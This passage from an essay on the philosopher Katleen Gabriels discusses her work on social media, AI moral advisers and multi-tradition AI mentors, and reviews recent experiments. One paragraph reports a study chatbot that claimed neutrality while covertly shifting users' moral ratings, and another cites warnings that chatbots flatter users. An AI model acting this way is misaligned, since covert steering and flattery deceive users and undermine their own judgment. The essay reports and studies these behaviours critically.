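Gabriels is less detailed on regulation. She reads the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as giving people a right to know how an AI system reached a decision, and complains that companies often can't or won't tell them. Lawyers disagree about how far that right extends. She also wants companies to have to publish how accurate their products are, which would at least let buyers compare them. After a round table at POLITICO's AI Summit in 2020, she observed that very few politicians have a background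 in science or technology. Their dependence on advisers may make them vulnerable to people who use the hype around AI to sell products, and lead them to underestimate the need for rules.

Gabriels uses the Dutch coronavirus app as an example of ethics by design done well. Citizens and ethicists took part from the beginning, and the process brought the conflict between privacy and public health into the open. Gabriels says nobody can calculate such a trade-off in a value-neutral way. The app shows that a government can organise ethics by design at short notice. It is less helpful as a model for companies, because the Dutch state didn't depend on advertising and had good reason to win public trust.

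### Columns, talks and a prize

Gabriels wrote at least eighteen columns for Innovation Origins. They cover deepfakes, smart toilets, women in universities and politicians' selfie campaigns. In one she compares facial recognition to the Manhattan Project, and in another she asks whether it is time for a virtual Socrates, a question she later pursued in her research on AI mentors. She has also commented for Wired and Vox, appeared on television, and been the first guest on the podcast DSMINDSETS (Maastricht University, *Episode 1*). In June 2023 the newspaper Het Laatste Nieuws asked her about the ethics of AI portraits of four Flemish celebrities.

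She spoke at New Scientist Live in 2019, the Dutch science gala in 2020, Nerdland in 2022 and a national day for science communication in 2023. In November 2022, she also gave a talk about *Regels voor robots* at the public library in Oss.

Caroline Pauwels, the rector of the VUB, invited Gabriels and Dooms to write *Van Melkweg tot moraal* ("From the Milky Way to Morality"), a pocket-sized essay on science and wonder. Pauwels wanted to bring an exact scientist and a philosopher together and to draw attention to women in science. Dooms and Gabriels (2020) start from Kant's pairing of the starry sky and the moral law. They write that the sky follows mathematical laws, whereas morality doesn't simply reduce to formulas. Gabriels also describes how technologies from in-vitro fertilisation to internet-connected pacemakers keep extending the definition of a human being.

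She said in 2020 that all this took up most of her free time, and she argued that universities should give academics credit for it. She joined a Maastricht working group on how to reward researchers who share their expertise on large social problems as well as those who publish in journals. In September 2021 she received the Edmond Hustinx Prize, which goes to a different Maastricht faculty each year and provides 15,000 euros for research. The jury praised the social impact of her work. According to Observant, that impact consists largely of raising awareness, which is hard to measure.

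### Social media and the right to refuse

In her public work Gabriels often discusses social media, which people use in exchange for their data, time and attention. Outrage holds attention, so the platforms have a reason to spread it. She told Maastricht University that people can leave a filter bubble quite easily by going offline, talking to others and reading a serious newspaper with different politics, but that they are often too lazy to do so. This criticism is rather harsh if, as she also says, companies design their products to exploit users' mental weaknesses.

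Gabriels doubts that better software will solve false news. When Facebook banned pages of the conspiracy movement QAnon, it also took down a Belgian satirical magazine by mistake, and she concluded that algorithms struggle with context. One error doesn't show how often algorithms fail, but satire is a good example because its meaning depends on more than its words.

Her essay in the KVAB report addresses what people can do if they can't log out, a problem *Onlife* had left open. In October 2023, Belgian newspapers reported that the grid operator Fluvius was taking someone to court for refusing a smart electricity meter. Gabriels admits that she doesn't know the facts of the case, but asks whether citizens with a valid reason, such as privacy, should have a right to refuse.

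She shows that people already resist technology. Max Schrems demanded his data from Facebook in 2011, received more than 1,200 pages and became a privacy activist. An Italian company sells knitwear with patterns that confuse facial recognition, so a street camera may register an animal instead of a person. Artists can use the program Nightshade to add noise to their digital work, which spoils it as training material for AI. People have also attached their activity trackers to their pets.

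Gabriels argues that a right to refuse certain kinds of AI in public infrastructure could protect users' autonomy, and compares it with the right to refuse unsafe work and the right to strike. She doesn't specify what form it should take. This is difficult to settle because most of her examples are tricks that work only while few people use them, and disguise doesn't work against a household electricity meter. A legal right would also need limits where one person's refusal burdens others.

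Gabriels is now vice-chair of the independent advisory council of Smartschool, a digital platform for Flemish schools. Smartschool and its partners are developing an AI tool that detects unusual learning delays and discreetly alerts the school. According to UHasselt's *Verslag citizen science deel 1*, the university built on the council's advice when it organised ethics workshops with pupils, teachers and other school staff at the start of the project. Holding workshops at this stage is close to what Gabriels means by ethics by design, although they can influence the tool only if the developers act on the findings.

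She and a student have also written a policy brief on Snapchat. Maastricht University's *Bringing research to the kitchen table* describes her complaint that politicians discuss TikTok and Instagram while Snapchat is often the most important platform for children from the age of eleven. The official minimum age is thirteen, but Gabriels says there is no real age check. The app's Snap Map can reveal where a child lives. Its "streaks" count the days on which two friends have exchanged messages, and some children hand their phone to a brother or sister before summer camp to avoid breaking one.

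Gabriels sees this as an example of technology shaping moral norms, because children grow up with the idea that they must always be available and visible. Conversations with young people support her description of the pressure, but they don't show how many feel it. The collection containing the brief went to Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament, but Gabriels also hoped to reach parents, many of whom don't realise how visible their children are.

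## Research, teaching and leadership at Maastricht since 2019

Gabriels moved from Eindhoven to Maastricht University's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in 2019 as an assistant professor. She told Observant that one of her reasons was that Dutch degree programmes paid more attention to the ethics of technology than Flemish ones did. Students don't always welcome the subject. She said some future engineers think "There goes our parish priest again" when she lectures to them.

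From August 2020 to September 2024, Gabriels directed Digital Society, an interdisciplinary bachelor's programme whose students learn to examine digital technology and its effects on society through the humanities and social sciences. She introduced these students to technology, having previously taught ethics to engineers in Eindhoven.

She became an associate professor in 2024 and succeeded Darian Meacham as head of the Department of Philosophy on 1 September 2026. The year is an inference, because Maastricht University's *Katleen Gabriels new Head of Department of Philosophy* gives only the day and month, but it dates her membership of the Maastricht Young Academy from 2022 to 2026 and mentions a committee she has belonged to since 2025.

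Outside Maastricht, she has sat on the steering committee of ETHICOMP, an international organisation for ethical computing, since 2015 and chaired it from 2021 to 2025. Since 2020 she has also been on the executive board of INSEIT, the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology, which organises the CEPE conferences on computer ethics.

### From a virtual Socrates to AI mentors

Her main philosophical work in this period concerns AI moral enhancement, the use of artificial intelligence to improve people's moral judgment or conduct. In her 2020 Innovation Origins column, *Moral advice straight from the computer*, she imagined a virtual Socrates that asks pertinent questions, points out flaws in people's thinking and finally gives moral advice. In July 2021, she and Richard Volkman, a philosopher at Southern Connecticut State University, presented *On the Limits of Safe Moral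 Enhancement through AI Mentors* at an online conference. In *AI Moral Enhancement*, published in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) no longer wanted a machine meant to give the right answer.

They start from Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu's 2018 proposal for an artificial moral adviser. On this view, people judge badly because they process information poorly, being short of time, stressed, biased and inconsistent. The adviser would compensate by imitating Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows everything relevant and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) describes how users choose a version of the adviser that fits their own values. It then suggests what an ideal observer with those values would do, and users can reject the suggestion. Giubilini and Savulescu argue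 in *The artificial moral advisor* that this would strengthen people's autonomy and keep the benefits of moral emotions without the prejudices.

### Consistency, practice and the missing answers

Volkman and Gabriels doubt that consistency always makes people better. A machine that consistently complied with the norms of Alabama in 1955 would have told Rosa Parks to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. She broke the law by refusing, and again by refusing to pay the fine. Volkman and Gabriels consider both acts justified, and they credit anger at injustice with fuelling the breakthroughs that followed.

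That is a good objection to a machine that follows the law, but Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an adviser that works from the user's values, so it might well have told someone who put equality first to stay seated. Consistency arguably supported Parks's refusal too, because segregation treated like cases differently. The example is a stronger objection to the adviser's lack of emotion, because a dispassionate adviser could weigh the risk of arrest against one seat on one bus and miss what made the humiliation intolerable.

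Relying on a machine could also weaken people's own judgment. Volkman and Gabriels don't measure any such decline, but they treat moral judgment as a skill that combines feeling and reasoning, and skills fade without practice. People might also use the machine's verdict to avoid a moral question, as a chief executive can by talking only about costs. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, share the worry about weakened judgment and compare it to people losing their sense of direction by always using GPS. The comparison is only suggestive, since people can go months without reading a map but face small moral choices every day.

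Their most important objection is that nobody could check whether the machine judges better than people, because that would require a list of correct moral answers, which nobody has. Volkman and Gabriels recall an experiment in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who have consensual sex once, using contraception. Most respondents condemned it, and many kept to their verdict even when they could not find a reason for it. It is unclear whether a morally competent machine should condemn the siblings, approve, or be equally unable to justify a verdict.

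The article contrasts this with Go, which is much simpler than morality. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later admired. The result of a Go game can settle such a dispute, but morality has no final score to settle one.

This argument is better than the one in *Rules for Robots* that fallible people can't make an infallible machine, but it doesn't cover every question. Volkman and Gabriels treat it as settled that Parks was right. Researchers could test a machine on cases like hers and distrust it if it failed, but passing wouldn't show that its answers to disputed questions were correct.

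In the article, Volkman and Gabriels doubted that AI would soon be capable of more nuanced judgment than a clever adolescent, and they called this decisive against letting machines decide. This part of the article is now dated. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, cites research in which people found AI systems more trustworthy on moral questions than human ethics experts. That trust doesn't prove the systems have good judgment, but it makes the risk of overreliance more pressing.

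### The dilemma for an assistant

Volkman and Gabriels argue that auxiliary enhancement, in which a machine helps with moral decisions but the person decides, faces a dilemma. In exhaustive enhancement, people hand over all moral decisions to a morally superior machine, which hardly anyone wants to do. Both terms come from Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers.

An assistant that only helps users apply the values they already have respects moral diversity but improves little. It would make someone with cruel values more consistently cruel. If designers build in better values, the assistant goes back to giving orders to users who don't share them, and those users can only obey or carry on as before.

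The second half of the dilemma overlooks persuasion. A user may hear a good argument and change their mind, which is neither obeying nor carrying on as before. Michał Klincewicz had proposed a machine that would persuade users of moral truths, and Volkman and Gabriels object that its persuasion would be one-sided. Their objection is a reason to want more voices, but it doesn't show that every assistant with values gives orders. Their own solution depends on the difference between persuading users and giving them orders.

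In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) agree that an assistant must justify its verdicts for users to take part in the deliberation. They add that an assistant relying on the user's own principles may become an echo chamber. Designers could exclude the worst principles, but deciding which to exclude is already a moral judgment.

### Why a neutral Socrates is too thin

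Lara and Deckers had tried to avoid the problem with an assistant that asks questions instead of recommending actions. Lara's later version, SocrAI, checks the user's facts, concepts and logic, explains what the main ethical theories hold on the issue, and warns the user when tiredness or stress may be affecting a decision. It takes no side on substantive values because, Lara argues, people can't call their values their own if a designer has steered them toward those values. He compares SocrAI to the Socrates of Plato's *Theaetetus*, who calls himself a midwife to other people's ideas.

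Volkman and Gabriels think this is the right direction but has too little substance. They write that the real Socrates had a point of view and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". Following Rosalind Hursthouse, they argue that a moral theory is inadequate if any clever adolescent can apply it without a sense of what is truly worthwhile. Checking for contradictions may make people more careful, but it doesn't confront them with a serious view of how to live.

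Volkman and Gabriels therefore propose several AI mentors, each representing one wisdom tradition. A virtual Epictetus, the Stoic philosopher, could debate with a virtual Confucius and with the user. The conversation would grow into a kind of book, with the user as co-author and final editor. Developers could add mentors one at a time, including rival interpretations of the same tradition. Volkman and Gabriels stress that these AI mentors are tools, closer to books than to people, and not real mentors, just as a Facebook friend need not be a friend.

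In 2023 the article cited a version of the language model GPT-3 that imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett well enough to fool experts on his work quite often. Today a general-purpose chatbot can argue like a Stoic after a short instruction, so building a rough version is no longer the main difficulty.

An invented example shows how the systems differ. A woman's father is 82 and has fallen twice. He refuses motion sensors in his house, and she wonders whether to install one secretly.

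- **The adviser:** She has told it that she ranks safety above privacy, so it recommends the sensor.
- **The neutral assistant:** It asks how likely another fall is, whether a sensor would prevent one or only report it, and whether she would accept the same treatment from her own children. It leaves the verdict to her.
- **The Stoic mentor:** It argues that his falls are outside her control but deceiving him would be her own act. It asks whether the sensor is for his sake or for her peace of mind.
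- **The Confucian mentor:** It objects that fear for an ageing parent is part of being a good daughter, not a weakness to overcome. It urges her to keep trying to persuade him, gently and openly, and to visit more often.

Both mentors oppose the secret sensor, but they disagree about her fear. She has to work out which of them is right, if either is.

### Who would use the mentors, and who would choose them

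Volkman and Gabriels accept that so many competing voices would make moral improvement harder. They think a philosopher should make things harder for people, rather than easier as scientists and engineers do, because people develop practical wisdom by working on difficult questions. Some of these conversations will end without an answer.

This fits their view of moral judgment as a skill, but it limits who would benefit. Lara admits that his assistant will attract only people who already value an examined life, and using several mentors that disagree takes even more patience. Other users might consult only the mentor that agrees with them. *AI as IA* (2025) suggests that people might consult several AI advisers and ask a moral one to help balance their advice. Someone who did that with the mentors would be relying on the artificial moral adviser again.

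Volkman and Gabriels would judge whether users have improved the way they judge philosophy students, by the clarity, cogency, profundity and sensitivity of their contributions. Landes and colleagues instead define moral enhancement as an improvement in people's motives. The difference matters because a person can discuss honesty brilliantly and still lie. Landes and colleagues prefer the Socratic design, but they also allow that a machine can make a definite claim and inspire thought if the user treats the claim as something to examine, so on their account a mentor with opinions could work too.

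Choosing the traditions requires moral judgment. Calling something a "wisdom tradition" already implies approval, and someone has to decide whether to include a mentor based on a fascist thinker. The same problem arises within a tradition. A virtual Aristotle faithful to his *Politics* would defend slavery, and a developer who removed that defence would be correcting Aristotle by a modern standard. Volkman and Gabriels also make tolerance and mutual respect rules of the debate, though not every tradition accepts them.

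The proposal is still defensible despite these objections, since readers learn from a library even though its collection reflects someone's choices. People can also criticise a visible selection of many views more easily than the hidden choice of a single view. But the mentors only reduce the problem of built-in values, and how well they do so depends largely on who may add a mentor or object to one.

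### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

The 2023 article reports no test of the system and calls it an empirical question whether such conversations would improve people. Some later experiments are relevant to parts of the idea.

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules and the other from the consequences for overall well-being. In the first study, 124 participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without help.

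Each chatbot strengthened its own way of thinking in the people who talked to it. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based thinking and 0.98 in consequence-based thinking. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. In a second study, the shifts also carried over to people's opinions of social and political policies.

Participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers. The results still suggest that a single mentor could convert people to its own way of thinking instead of training them, which supports the call for several mentors. Neither chatbot significantly weakened the other way of thinking, so talking to both might strengthen both, but each participant in the first study talked to only one.

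A chatbot's claim to be neutral does little to protect users. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot instructed to act as a dialogue coach with a "neutral position", but also to push users' ratings of an immoral event in a set direction without telling them. It had to raise first ratings below five on a nine-point scale and lower those above five. A mentor could also have a hidden aim, but users at least expect a Stoic mentor to argue for Stoicism.

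Volkman and Gabriels also hope that mentors can do better than books. In *Bridging ancient wisdom and cognitive engagement*, Chauhan and Dutt (2026) divided 60 people into three equal groups. For seven minutes, one group used a chatbot based on the Bhagavad Gita, a classic of Indian philosophy, another read the same material on paper, and the third sat quietly. Both the chatbot and the reading improved moral understanding compared with no teaching. This doesn't show that a chatbot teaches better than a book, and the study was a weak test of dialogue because the chatbot users typed in prepared questions.

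*The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compares AI personas as moral assistants. The Socratic persona reasoned well but lacked emotional attunement, while a "guardian angel" persona responded best to emotions. The study recommends the Socratic persona for users who explicitly ask to explore their values.

A mentor also has to turn a general value into advice for a particular case. Galatolo and colleagues found that open models were worse at this than at judging whether an action fits a given rule. Their best model overall, Qwen 2.5-32B, produced acceptable reasoning in about 70% of cases when deriving a rule from a value and 97% when applying one. They didn't test reasoning models, and newer systems have overtaken the models they tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what a mentor could do now.

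Richter warns that chatbots tend to flatter users by affirming their ideas, whereas critical judgment develops through the kind of resistance that good friends and teachers offer. Mentors with their own convictions should provide some resistance, but a flattering model could play a Stoic who always agrees with the user. None of these experiments had mentors from several traditions debate each other, the most distinctive part of Volkman and Gabriels's proposal.

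### The EU's AI Act and monitoring in families

Since 2023 Gabriels has been a co-investigator in REMIT (Reignite Multilateralism via Technology), a Maastricht-led project funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme until 2027. According to Maastricht University, she studies the moral underpinnings of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

Research by others suggests why the subject needs a philosopher. *Normative challenges of risk regulation of artificial intelligence* points out that applying the AI Act requires choices about values, such as how much risk is acceptable and what to do when values conflict. The law assigns these choices to different actors, and the study calls for further political and scientific debate so that the choices have democratic legitimacy.

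In her other current project, Moral Monitoring, which runs from 2025 to 2028, she returns to the tracking of family members. In December 2024 the Dutch Research Council (NWO) awarded her an Aspasia grant of €120,000 for it. These grants, which were conditional on promotion to associate professor, went to female assistant professors whose applications for a larger grant, the Vidi, had received very good evaluations but no funding.

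The project examines technomoral change, a change in moral norms and practices that accompanies a change in technology. In *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?*, Hillenbrink and Löhr give the example of the mechanical ventilator, which challenged the concept of death. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) distinguish effects on how people make moral decisions, relate to each other and perceive a situation. Monitoring could have all three effects in a family. An alert may prompt parents to step in where they would once have waited, children may feel less trusted, and relatives may come to see an untracked child as neglected.

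Maastricht University's *Katleen Gabriels awarded NWO Aspasia grant* lists three questions: how smart monitoring can contribute to flourishing lives, how far it destabilises moral relations between parents and children, and how far traditional ideas of care, autonomy and responsibility can still guide people. Gabriels will collect data in the Netherlands and Flanders on how users deal with these values day to day, and where they struggle. She then wants to combine different perspectives in a normative framework. The announcement predates any results and doesn't give the number of participants or the method of data collection.

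This kind of fieldwork can supply the evidence on care and control that her 2016 article on tracking apps lacked. But as with her Second Life interviews, talking only to current users can't show that norms have changed. For that, she would also need a comparison, for instance with families that don't monitor or with the same families some years later.

The project covers the care of older parents as well as the upbringing of younger children, and the arguments about children don't easily apply to older parents. Parents usually expect to supervise a child less as the child grows up, but supervision of an ageing parent is likely to increase, and that parent is an adult who may have refused it.
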